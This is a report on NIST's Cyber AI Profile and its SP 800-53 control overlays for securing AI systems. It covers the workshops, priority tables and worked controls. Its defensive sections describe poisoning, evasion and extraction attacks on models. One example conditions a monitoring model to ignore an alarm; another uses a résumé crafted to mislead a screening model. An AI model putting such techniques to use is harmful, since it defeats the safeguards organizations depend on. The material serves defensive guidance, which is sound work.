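# NIST's Cyber AI Profile and SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems

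## How the work began and who leads it, February to September 2025

The Cyber AI Profile and the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) are cybersecurity guidelines for artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, has worked on both since 2025. The Profile describes the results an organization should aim for when it runs AI systems, defends itself with AI or faces attackers who use AI. The overlays list specific safeguards for particular uses of AI.

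Neither the Profile nor the overlays are binding on their own. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which it describes as voluntary guidance, and NIST tells organizations that they do not have to use the overlays. An agency or a customer could still require either one in a policy or a contract. In autumn 2026 NIST replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in both project names, but the published drafts keep the original names.

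### Outcomes and controls

The CSF lists outcomes under six headings, called Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each Function is divided into Categories, and each Category into Subcategories, which are the most specific outcomes. For example, one Category under Protect, PR.AA, is that only authorized people, services and hardware can access an organization's assets, with limits that match the risk of unauthorized access. The CSF doesn't specify how to achieve these outcomes, so a small firm might use passwords and a locked server room, while a bank might use hardware keys and automated reviews.

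SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are specific safeguards. Under control AC-06, Least Privilege, an organization gives each user, and each program acting for a user, only the access that the task requires. For instance, someone who labels training images doesn't need to be able to overwrite the finished model. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) lists AC-06 among the possible protections against model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to make it misbehave. AC-06 is one way to work towards the outcome in PR.AA, but an organization would normally need several other controls to achieve it.

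NIST's standard way of adapting the CSF to a special purpose is the Community Profile, which prioritizes the CSF's outcomes for organizations that share a sector, technology or type of threat. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025) used an older Profile for fast-charging electric vehicles as a model. One row in that Profile covers the outcome that an organization coordinates security roles with its partners. For vehicle makers, the row mentions the people who design the car and those who maintain its firmware. For charging equipment, it mentions installation and upkeep. It adds nothing for cloud providers and utilities because the general outcome already covers them. NIST proposed the same kind of table for AI, with a column for each of the Profile's three parts, or Focus Areas, and assumed that readers already had a cybersecurity program to supplement.

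Organizations using SP 800-53 usually start with a baseline, a ready-made set of controls from a companion volume, SP 800-53B. The moderate baseline, for example, suits systems whose compromise would do serious but not severe harm. An overlay is a set of controls selected and adjusted for a particular technology, mission or setting. It can add controls to a baseline, remove them, change their wording, fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, or include advice on implementation. NIST calls these changes tailoring. NIST (2026) also allows an overlay that does not start from a baseline, and any interested group may write one.

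NIST planned to publish the Profile in stages. A concept paper came first, and a preliminary draft would then show the direction of the technical content. Comments on that draft would shape the initial public draft, the first full version. After that, NIST's August 2025 roadmap showed a second public draft, with a question mark beside it, and then the final Profile.

### Who leads each project

Katerina Megas and Barbara Cuthill of NIST's Applied Cybersecurity Division lead the Profile and are listed first on its preliminary draft. The other seven authors wrote it as staff of MITRE, a non-profit, at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the NIST centre where government, companies and academics work on practical security problems. One of them, Julie Nethery Snyder, is a principal at MITRE who advises federal agencies and critical infrastructure industries on privacy and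 cybersecurity risk. Megas came to the Profile from Internet of Things cybersecurity. In August 2025, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave her title as program manager for that field.

Cherilyn Pascoe gave the NCCoE's welcome at the first workshop in April 2025 and the opening remarks at the second in January 2026. She also contributed to the method, writing NIST's 2024 draft guide to creating Community Profiles with Snyder and a third author.

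Victoria Yan Pillitteri, a supervisory computer scientist, presents COSAiS for NIST. She leads the team that develops NIST's risk-management guidance for federal agencies under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Her colleague Apostol Vassilev presented the overlays with her in September 2025. The division of labour was the same at the second workshop. The agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) lists Snyder presenting the Profile, Pillitteri presenting the overlays, Cuthill moderating a panel and Megas closing the morning.

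The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a different part of NIST, though its work is easily confused with these two projects. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-formed it on 3 June 2025 to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and to reach voluntary testing agreements with developers. Pillitteri and Vassilev reported that by September it had completed ten voluntary pre-release national-security tests of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI also has a mandate to develop best practices for AI security with other NIST groups, and it runs separate work on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools. The Profile and overlay teams write guidance for organizations that build or use AI models, but do not test models themselves.

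### The February 2025 concept paper

NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI Workshop Concept Paper* (2025), dated 14 February, drew on what cybersecurity staff had told the agency. They lacked a consistent vocabulary for AI's effect on security strategy and did not agree on what that effect was. They also had existing operations to run, and NIST thought neutral guidance would help them decide what to do first. NIST argued that existing standards could still work if adapted to AI, and did not conclude that AI called for a new discipline.

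NIST proposed to cover three sources of risk:

- **Securing AI system components.** An organization that adopts AI acquires new things to protect, such as the model and the data pipelines that feed it. It may also have to revise its access rules, staff training and contracts with AI suppliers.
- **Thwarting AI-enabled cyber attacks.** AI makes it easier for attackers to exploit known weaknesses and to design an attack for one particular target.
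- **Using AI for cyber defence.** AI tools can speed up the response to threats. They also add infrastructure to monitor, and staff may rely on them too heavily when a threat is new.

These later became the Focus Areas, which NIST shortens to Secure, Thwart and Defend. Only Secure is about protecting AI systems. Thwart is relevant even to organizations that have never bought an AI product.

Much of the paper consisted of questions, with answers due by 14 March. NIST asked whether it should adapt its cybersecurity guidance to AI or add cybersecurity to its AI guidance. It also asked whether these were the right three areas and whether one was missing. Other questions were whether the work should include failures of AI design and implementation, which can happen without an attacker, and how it should treat privacy.

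The first question most affected the document's final form, because NIST already had two other frameworks relevant to the subject, the Privacy Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), its broader guide to the risks AI poses to people, organizations and society. The paper described several ways to connect them. NIST could write one Profile based on the CSF and map it to the others, or write three Profiles so that each profession could start from the framework it knew. It could list shared concepts beside each CSF Subcategory, which would be more useful as a reference than as an explanation. Or it could build a single Profile around an activity common to all three, such as data governance. NIST initially proposed starting with the CSF.

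### The workshop of 3 April 2025

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2025) recorded broad support for the three areas and for starting with CSF 2.0 in written comments submitted before participants met at the NCCoE, though some commenters wanted the AI RMF built in. Megas said stakeholders had urged NIST to "not reinvent the wheel", according to Friedman's *NIST launches work to develop artificial intelligence profile of cybersecurity framework* (2025). Commenters also asked for help based on SP 800-53, an early sign of demand for the overlays.

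In the morning, panelists from Databricks, Google, Protect AI and stackArmor discussed protecting AI systems, with Pillitteri as moderator. Panelists from CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, OpenPolicy and Trend Micro discussed attack and defence. In the afternoon, participants rotated through three closed discussions on the Focus Area descriptions, the Profile's likely uses and priorities within the CSF. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could not reveal who had said what.

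That rule limits what outsiders can learn about the balance of opinion. The public account is also NIST's own, and two of the Profile's authors, Snyder and Bronwyn Patrick, wrote it. In NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*, they reported that participants generally found the Profile useful and agreed to start with the CSF. Participants wanted it to suit organizations of different sizes and to reduce duplication among frameworks. Their more specific requests included:

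- a common vocabulary for AI and cybersecurity specialists, together with mappings to other frameworks and international standards;
- better knowledge of the AI supply chain, including where models, software libraries and data come from and how a supplier's model changes over time;
- a separate Focus Area for sensitive data and privacy;
- guidance on how to implement controls for AI systems, beyond a statement of outcomes.

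Some participants suggested using cryptographic signatures to show that nobody has altered a model, and an AI "software bill of materials" to list a system's components. They also wanted incident plans that treat an attack on a model differently from an ordinary breach. After a poisoning attack, for example, staff might restore the last known good version of the model.

NIST acted on some of these requests more fully than others. It kept three Focus Areas and placed data governance among the challenges under Secure, while a separate NIST project worked on a data governance Profile. It also set up a separate project for implementation guidance. In a May 2025 NIST blog post, *Cybersecurity and AI*, Pillitteri cited strong demand from federal and private organizations and announced plans for overlays. She wanted NIST to develop the overlays and the Cyber AI Profile at the same time so that each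 could inform the other. NIST launched the overlay project, COSAiS, that August. Pillitteri and Vassilev's September slides listed a separate AI RMF profile for cybersecurity as in planning, with no concept note yet.

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Snyder and Patrick, 2026) summarizes the April 2025 discussions and the comments that informed them. NIST published the report as IR 8578 on 3 August 2026, sixteen months after the workshop and almost eight months after the preliminary draft. Earlier publication might have helped readers understand that draft.

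### The working sessions of August and September 2025

NIST then held three online sessions, one for each Focus Area. The session on Secure was scheduled for 5 August, but NIST called it off after attendees had trouble signing on to Zoom, as Friedman (2025) reported in *NIST cancels first virtual working session on next steps*. NIST moved it to 26 August, so the session on Defend came first, on 19 August. The session on Thwart followed on 2 September.

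The project team guided discussion with CSF "heatmaps", which it had introduced in April. Staff matched the threats and remedies in published AI security advice to CSF outcomes and gave each Category an emphasis score from 0 to 1. The advice came from sources such as Google, Databricks, the EU's cybersecurity agency and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The table compares selected scores from the April map with those for two of the summer sessions.

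| CSF Category | April, all areas | Secure | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk management | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Risk assessment | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Data security | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Awareness and training | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Incident mitigation | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The top Category on every map scores exactly 1.0, which suggests that the scores are relative and that small differences between columns mean little. NIST also warned that the maps were for discussion only. They measure what publishers of security advice had written about, so a low score may mean that a subject was unimportant or, just as easily, that it had been neglected. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* lists the participants' concerns session by session, and these suggest that some of the low-scoring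 subjects had been neglected.

**Defend.** Participants saw many opportunities in AI, especially for detecting and analysing threats, managing risk before an incident and supporting security governance. They worried mostly about products they had not built, because they wanted to know how suppliers had trained them and found it hard to tell which ones contained AI. They asked for monitoring and logging, and for security controls within the prompts that direct an AI tool. NIST acknowledged in its invitation that no widely recognized benchmark measured how well AI works in security tools, which left buyers with little basis for comparing products.

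The Secure session covered models, data pipelines, the interfaces AI systems use to call other software, and services from outside suppliers. Participants prioritized governance and risk assessment, and asked for more openness in the supply chain. They also described pressure inside their organizations to adopt AI quickly, with no clear owner for the risk. The published advice offered them little help with that problem, judging by the score of 0.06 for roles and responsibilities.

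Zenity's *Why Detection?*, an attendee's account, put attendance at more than 300 and described a clear rise since April in the importance participants gave to the Detect Function. It suggested that companies had begun to run AI agents in earnest and needed to see what those agents were doing on their networks. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the explanation is plausible, and agents had already come up in the written comments before April.

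**Thwart.** Topics ranged from adaptive malware and tailored phishing to the automated discovery of unknown software flaws. Participants said the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks made it hard to respond, and they wanted to share intelligence about them. They considered identity critical in dealings between people and machines and between machines. They were wary of purely technical defences, which other technology can defeat, and called continuous training essential. In the map for this session in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025), awareness and training scored 0.08, and no Category under Respond scored more than 0.17. The existing literature therefore barely supplied the help practitioners wanted with response and training, and collecting references would not be enough to fill those rows of the Profile.

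In all three sessions, participants reported a strong need for guidance on risk assessment. They also still lacked a common vocabulary, a gap NIST had identified in February. After the sessions, the team turned to writing the preliminary draft. The slides of 2 September listed 6 November as a tentative date for the second workshop, but NIST published the draft in December and held the workshop in January 2026.

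## The preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, December 2025

NIST published the preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile as NIST IR 8596 on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. According to NIST's news release, more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest. Six tables, one for each CSF Function, fill 72 of the draft's 98 numbered pages. Together they cover all 106 Subcategories and describe what AI changes about each outcome and how urgent it is.

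### Readers and scope

Megas and colleagues wrote the Profile for almost any organization. Their intended readers include developers of AI and organizations that buy it, either as a separate product such as a chatbot or within other products, such as software that balances demand across a power grid. The Profile is also for organizations that want AI in their security tools, or that expect attackers to use it to write convincing malicious emails. A security team could use the Profile to set a budget, choose which outcomes to assess or tell a supplier what the team expects.

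The preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile leaves "AI" undefined so that the document stays useful as the field changes. It uses "AI systems" for any system with AI capabilities, whether AI is the whole product or one component. Its examples include large language models, agents, search engines, and expert systems, and the techniques it lists include regression and A* search, a decades-old method of finding the shortest route. Organizations therefore don't have to argue about whether a product counts as AI, but some of the advice applies to only some of these systems. A warning about malicious prompts, for example, is irrelevant to a regression model that forecasts sales.

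The Profile covers only cybersecurity. The AI RMF refers readers to the CSF for security risks, so the Profile expands on that part of the AI RMF. By December 2025, NIST had chosen one of the designs it suggested in February, a single CSF-based Profile mapped to its other frameworks, but had not finished the mapping. The draft did not yet connect the Profile to the AI RMF row by row. NIST was revising the AI RMF under America's AI Action Plan, which the White House had released in July, and put off including it until a later version.

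### Secure, Defend and Thwart

**Secure** is about "managing cybersecurity challenges when integrating AI into organizational ecosystems and infrastructure". It applies to a restaurant that uses AI to forecast demand, an insurer that uses it to set premiums and a company whose chatbot handles first contact with customers. Each has to protect the AI system, its supply chain (including training data) and the other systems and data it relies on. Megas and colleagues consider this harder than protecting ordinary software, because AI behaves less predictably and its flaws are harder to find and diagnose. Some flaws are inherent in the model or its training data, so a software patch may not remove them.

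**Defend** is about "identifying opportunities to use AI to enhance cybersecurity processes and activities", and about understanding the problems that come with doing so. AI can sort through large numbers of alerts, pick out the serious ones and suggest what to do during an attack. The draft's other examples include:

- finding unwanted changes in system settings;
- predicting when equipment will reach the end of its life;
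- spotting unusual behaviour by users;
- creating realistic attack scenarios for staff training;
- working out which systems to restore first after an incident.

Some security teams were also experimenting with groups of agents that identify attacks, act against them and check one another's work. NIST advised organizations to keep evaluating whether such tools were mature enough for their needs.

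**Thwart** is about "building resilience to protect against new AI-enabled threat vectors". The Cyber AI Profile describes AI-enabled attacks as faster, larger in scale, easier to launch and more adaptable than other attacks. In one example, an attacker builds a personal profile of a target from social media and then sends a tailored message, perhaps with faked audio or video. In another, AI generates malware that runs from a computer's memory and evades antivirus software that looks for known signatures. AI agents can also carry out successive stages of an attack, from studying a network to stealing passwords and collecting data. For this example, the draft cites Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign that attackers ran with AI.

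The three areas depend on one another. A defensive AI tool is itself an AI system, so an organization has to secure it before relying on it. The draft's row on supply chain strategy gives the example of a monitoring model that keeps learning from daily network activity. An attacker finds out how to trigger its alarm without disrupting the network, and does so repeatedly. The model may learn to treat the behaviour as a false alarm and stop alerting staff, and the attacker can then use the same behaviour in a real attack. The draft suggests stopping the model from learning while in use, or validating the data it learns from.

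Thwart also depends on the other two areas. Secure supplies the basic protections that AI-enabled attackers have to get past, and knowing how attackers use AI helps an organization decide which protections to strengthen. In more than a dozen rows, the Thwart column refers readers to Defend for further guidance.

### How the tables work

Each row begins with a CSF Subcategory, followed by general considerations that apply to more than one Focus Area. Each Focus Area then has a column with a proposed priority, sample considerations and informative references, which are laws, standards and research that an organization can consult. The Defend column sometimes adds opportunities to use AI to achieve the Subcategory's outcome. Where the draft identifies nothing specific to AI, it states that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

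The priorities have three levels:

- **1 (High):** the most critical outcomes for the Focus Area, which an organization should usually address first, as far as its resources allow.
- **2 (Moderate):** the outcomes to address next.
- **3 (Foundational):** outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent. NIST stresses that this does not mean low priority and that every Subcategory deserves consideration.

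The priority numbers do not measure how hard an outcome is to achieve. Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities "a subjective exercise" that draws on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They give no scoring formula, so a reader cannot recalculate a priority or see how close it came to the next level. Organizations may change the numbers, use a different scale or work on one Focus Area at a time.

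The table below shows how many Subcategories have priority 1 in each Focus Area.

| Function | Subcategories | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **106** | **23** | **28** | **24** |

An organization that started with the 1s would therefore have 23 to 28 unranked outcomes to work on in each Focus Area. Govern has more 1s for Defend than for the other areas, partly because a tool that acts on its own needs rules and someone accountable for it. One row, for example, advises organizations to assign responsibility for automated blocking. Protect has the most 1s for Thwart, since much of the defence against AI-enabled attacks is access control, training and well-maintained software and hardware. The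 only 1 under Recover is for Defend, in the row on choosing and prioritizing recovery actions.

Six Subcategories have priority 1 in all three areas. They cover finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats, estimating the likelihood and impact of those threats, training staff in general, keeping logs and establishing the cause of an incident. The priority given to training is surprising because it scored low in the summer heatmaps, but it matches what participants had asked for.

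The draft gives practitioners priorities and some short advice on responding to AI-enabled attacks, but almost nothing further to read. Under Respond and Recover, 18 of the 21 rows have no AI-specific references for Thwart, only a note that they are pending.

### One row in full: PR.AA-05

PR.AA-05 is a Subcategory under Protect. Its outcome is that an organization sets access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and applies the principles of least privilege and separation of duties. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person controls all of it.

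The general advice is to treat AI systems separately from other users of a network, with their own permissions and authorization policies, and to give each AI agent only the permissions its role requires.

| Focus Area | Priority | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, so they may need new policies on permissions. |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual sign-ins that older rules might miss. Organizations should review the privileges of defensive agents over time, as they do for other privileged accounts. |
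| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply. Access policies need to be robust because attackers may use AI to obtain passwords and access keys, for example by guessing them on a large scale. |

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer complaints. Following the general advice, the retailer would give the agent its own account, which might let it read a customer's orders but not change payment details. If the retailer also used an agent to lock suspicious accounts, its security team would periodically check whether that agent still needed all its permissions. The advice under Thwart would apply even if the retailer used no AI, because attackers could still use AI to guess its employees' passwords.

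The references leave much of the work to the reader. The general column lists twelve SP 800-53 controls, including AC-06, Least Privilege. NIST copied the list unchanged from its existing mapping between the CSF and SP 800-53, so nobody selected these controls with AI in mind. Two of them, AC-18 on wireless access and AC-19 on mobile devices, have little to do with an agent's permissions. The Secure column adds 23 entries from Databricks' AI security framework and several from OWASP and from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, without ranking them or explaining what each contributes.

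Thwart has only two references, a research paper on evaluating AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks and NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which many other rows also cite. The taxonomy may soon be out of date, because on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks on AI agents.

### Why priorities can differ within a row

In 24 of the 106 rows, one Focus Area has priority 1 while another has priority 3. One is PR.PS-02, the outcome that an organization maintains, replaces and removes software according to risk. Its priority is 3 for Secure and Defend but 1 for Thwart.

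For Secure, the Cyber AI Profile states that standard practices apply, since an organization can patch the software around an AI model much as it patches other software. For Defend, it recommends regularly patching AI frameworks and libraries. For Thwart, it calls for additional scanning and replacement of code, because attackers could use AI to target any code that is insecure, untested or poorly maintained. AI-enabled attackers can exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale, as the profile explains in ID.RA-08, a row on handling vulnerability reports that has the same three priorities. Updates are therefore more urgent even for systems unconnected with AI, such as an old payroll server.

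PR.DS-10, on protecting data while a system is using it, shows the opposite pattern, with priority 1 for Secure and Defend and 3 for Thwart. Megas and colleagues explain that an organization can tightly control which records a conventional database query returns, but an AI system that searches by meaning is harder to control and may share something the user should not see. Their general rule is that a model is as sensitive as the data used to train it and the data it can reach in use. For Defend, they suggest keeping sensitive data out of prompts where possible and filtering the output. They found nothing specific to AI-enabled attacks to add under Thwart.

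These differences make the three columns more useful than a single score. Averaging the columns for PR.PS-02 would make software maintenance look unimportant, even though it is among the most urgent tasks for one of the three areas.

### What the format can and cannot do

The tables help an organization see where its existing security program already covers AI and where it may need to change. A reader needs both the priority and the advice, because the priority does not show whether the advice is new. PR.AA-05 has priority 1 for Thwart even though its recommended practices are not new. ID.IM-04, on incident response plans, has priority 3 for Secure, so a team that began with the priority 1 items could be unprepared for its first AI incident. Its advice is specific to AI and recommends reducing what the model can access, looking for the problem in the model's logs, and restoring an earlier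 stable version of the model, or even of the dataset.

The draft was also meant to explain every priority of 1 or 2, but some cells lack an explanation. The row on allocating resources, GV.RR-03, has priority 2 for Secure, and the only comment in that cell is that standard practices apply. A company that wanted to lower the priority would not know why it was set at 2.

A larger limitation is that the draft rarely specifies a safeguard. To apply least privilege to an agent, an organization might give it a read-only account, require a person to approve certain actions or issue credentials that expire after an hour. PR.AA-05 gives no guidance on choosing among these and no interval for reviewing privileges. Some rows are more concrete. For example, PR.PS-05 suggests that organizations should usually isolate, monitor, restrict or forbid agents' execution of arbitrary code, but it gives no criteria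 for choosing among these options.

The draft is no more specific about testing. Under ID.IM-01, it advises organizations to choose measures that suit their goals, since one may care more about false alarms and another about missed attacks. The draft sets no acceptable error rate and describes no test procedure. An auditor could use the Profile to ask whether a company had considered an outcome, but would need another standard to judge whether the company's safeguards worked.

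This vagueness comes partly from the CSF itself, and it lets the same row apply to both a restaurant and a power company. NIST planned to provide more detail in the COSAiS overlays, which the draft presents as a companion focused on implementation.

### Questions for reviewers

NIST described the tables as an early version that could change significantly. Its main questions for reviewers were:

- How would they use the Profile, and did it cover enough topics to help them set priorities?
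- Did the descriptions of the Focus Areas match how organizations use AI, and was anything missing?
- Was it useful to see all three Focus Areas side by side, or would separate versions be better?
- Would a spreadsheet or NIST's online reference tool be easier to use than static tables?
- How well did the advice fit existing practices and standards, and were there gaps?
- How should the considerations specific to AI affect the priority of each Subcategory?
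- Which references should NIST add, and why?
- Which terms belonged in the glossary?

The glossary was still an empty appendix. The question about priorities was more fundamental, because it showed that NIST had assigned all 318 priorities while still looking for a method of assigning them. After analysing the responses, NIST (2026) took proposed changes to the Profile's elements and contents back to its community of interest in April 2026.

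## The control overlays, August 2025 to January 2026

The Cyber AI Profile recommends limiting an AI agent's access but doesn't explain how. Participants in the April 2025 workshop had asked for help implementing controls, so NIST started the COSAiS overlays. By the second workshop, in January 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline of one overlay, with 11 controls worked out as examples.

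### Why NIST planned several overlays

In the May 2025 blog post that announced the work, NIST proposed small, separate overlays that organizations could combine as needed, instead of one overlay for all AI. Pillitteri wanted them separate because many organizations will use AI without ever developing it. AI systems also need many of the same controls as other software, and she saw no reason to repeat them, so each overlay would cover only the controls that work differently for AI or that address a risk specific to AI. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot already knows how to back up a server, but it is less likely to know how to stop the chatbot from revealing patient records.

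NIST already had overlays for industrial control equipment and high-performance computing, and other US government bodies had written them for national security systems and especially valuable federal systems.

### The concept paper of 14 August 2025

NIST (2025) released the concept paper with a proposed action plan and asked for comments on both. The paper, as quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI systems as mostly software, but says they "introduce different security challenges and risks than traditional software". It adds that their security is closely tied to the security of the infrastructure they run on. That tie is a reason to reuse SP 800-53, with changes to account for the different risks.

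The overlays were to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, including in parts that ordinary software lacks, such as training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. The paper proposed five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* also describes:

- **Generative AI.** Employees use a large language model to write summaries or analyse data. The model may run on the organization's own machines or a supplier's, and it may look up information in internal documents, on the web or in both.
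- **Predictive AI.** A model uses past data to predict an outcome or behaviour. Examples include recommending products, deciding whether to grant credit and reviewing résumés.
- **Single agents.** An AI agent plans and takes actions towards a complex goal with limited human supervision.
- **Multi-agent systems.** Several agents coordinate their actions towards such a goal.
- **AI developers.** NIST proposed to map SP 800-53 controls to its existing advice for developers on secure software practices and on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

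NIST defines the first four use cases by the type of AI and the fifth by the reader's job, so a company that both builds and uses agents might need two overlays.

On the same day, NIST opened a Slack channel for drafting the overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST's bulletin to the Profile's community of interest, described the channel as a subgroup of that community. Members could contribute to the overlays, comment on work in progress and join discussions led by the project's principal investigators. NIST planned to discuss working drafts there, so participants could influence the text before a formal comment period.

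### From attacks to controls

Pillitteri and Vassilev explained the proposed method in September 2025. It has four steps:

1. Choose a use case.
2. Assess the cybersecurity risks that AI adds.
3. Select controls for those risks and tailor them.
4. Compare them with the controls that the organization already has, and identify the gaps.

They illustrated the last two steps with model poisoning. Their 11 possible protections included least privilege, software integrity checks and supplier controls. An organization would then ask which of these it already applied and whether they covered the AI system. For example, a company might check its software for unauthorized changes but not its model files.

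The annotated outline that NIST (2026) released on 8 January applied the method to predictive AI. For the second step, NIST relied on its own catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. The current edition, AI 100-2e2025, is dated 24 March 2025 on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* page. It gives each type of attack an identification number and discusses ways to reduce the risk. The attacks relevant to predictive AI include:

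- **poisoning**, which can target the training data as well as the model;
- **evasion**, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it;
- **extraction**, in which an attacker uses a model's responses to learn about the model or its training data.

NIST matched the attacks and remedies to SP 800-53 controls. It then identified the controls in the moderate baseline, which it assumed organizations already had, and tailored its selection to the use case. The overlay includes a baseline control only if AI changes how an organization should apply it, so it leaves out controls such as locks on a server room.

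The matching of entries to attacks was still rough in January. The entry on automated monitoring, SI-04(02), discusses poisoning, evasion and extraction but cites only one attack number, NISTAML.031. The entry on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, also cites only that number, while the entry on data theft cites it with four others. The entries give the numbers without names, so a reader must look up each attack in the taxonomy.

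### Equipment maintenance and job applicants

NIST combined the concept paper's four predictive-AI cases into two for the outline. Each combined case covers models on the organization's own premises and models that a supplier hosts in the cloud.

**Predictive maintenance.** A model analyses data from sensors or other monitoring to predict when equipment will fail, and the system issues work orders for repairs. The organization updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The data is proprietary.

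**Screening job applicants.** A model scans résumés, predicts how well each candidate would do and automates the first round of screening. The organization updates the model after interviews and hires. The model's input comes from the public.

This difference in input affects security. To feed false data to the maintenance model, an attacker would usually have to tamper with a sensor or get into the company's network, but anyone can send an employer a résumé, which could contain text designed to mislead the model that reads it. Both models also learn from results, so a successful deception could influence later predictions. For example, if a misleading résumé got someone hired, the employer might then train the model on that hire as an example of success.

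The outline did not yet include advice based on these differences. NIST proposed that entries could distinguish between private and public data, and between local and cloud models, but none of the 11 worked entries mentions sensors or job applicants. In three of them, on software development and testing, NIST assumes the same methods apply whether the organization or an outside supplier develops the system. A buyer may find that hard to check, since participants in the summer sessions had complained that they couldn't tell how suppliers trained their products.

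### What the 11 worked entries change

Each entry follows a template that records whether the control is in the moderate baseline, when it applies (during training, deployment, maintenance or continuously), what NIST assumes is already in place, how NIST has tailored the control and which attacks are relevant. Five of the 11 controls are in the baseline. A number in brackets marks a control enhancement, an addition that strengthens a basic control.

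| Control or enhancement | In moderate baseline | Main point of the AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Limit the access of services, models and pipelines as well as people |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Include machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Check how even minor changes could alter the model's behaviour |
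| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Adapt scanning to AI components, and scan after major changes |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Track weaknesses in the model, its data and the tools used to build it |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Do not deploy a model until it meets the organization's standards |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems |
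| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring | No | Watch for harmful inputs and uncontrolled model updates |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Test whether users can extract information through the model |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Check incoming data for system commands |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Monitor activity around the training data and the model |

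NIST tailored all 11 controls by adding to their explanatory text, called the Discussion, and didn't rewrite any requirements. Only RA-05 also sets a parameter, under which an organization should scan for vulnerabilities when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at regular intervals it chooses based on risk.

These limited changes let assessors use the existing procedures in SP 800-53A, the companion guide to testing controls. But the Discussion explains a requirement without adding to it, so a company could limit its employees' access, ignore the new advice on training pipelines and still argue that it had met AC-06.

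#### AC-06, Least Privilege

The moderate baseline already includes AC-06. In the overlay, NIST extends the control's guidance to every person, service, model and pipeline involved in a predictive AI system. A pipeline is the automated process that prepares data and trains a model. NIST suggests separate identities for training pipelines, the services that run the finished model and the agents that monitor it. Each account should have access only to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs.

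A manufacturer that predicts equipment failures might apply this advice as follows:

- The training pipeline can read past sensor data and save a new model, but cannot issue work orders.
- The service that makes predictions can read live sensor data and load the approved model, but cannot change the model or its training data.
- The monitoring agent can read logs and raise an alarm, but cannot delete the logs.

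With separate accounts for the three tasks, an attacker who took over the prediction service could still cause false work orders, but could not poison the next version of the model through that account. With one shared account, the attacker could do both. NIST also expects permissions to change over a system's life. For example, engineers might need broad access to the data while they build the model and much less after its release.

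This is more specific than the Profile's row on access permissions, which recommends separate permissions for AI systems but not for the parts of a single system. But the entry sets no schedule for reviewing permissions and does not specify which actions need human approval.

#### SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration

Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of information out of a system. SC-07(10) strengthens SC-07, Boundary Protection, which covers the points where a system connects to the outside. The enhancement is not in the moderate baseline, so an organization that implemented only that baseline would not have it.

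Exfiltration usually involves copying files to an outside server, but a user can also extract information about an AI model or its training data through normal use. Suppose an employer's screening tool gives each applicant a score. Someone could submit hundreds of résumés that differ in one detail and compare the scores to work out what the model rewards. They could then write a résumé that deceives the model, or sell a copy of the scoring method. Each score is a small, legitimate response, so a tool that looks for large or unusual file transfers might miss the attack.

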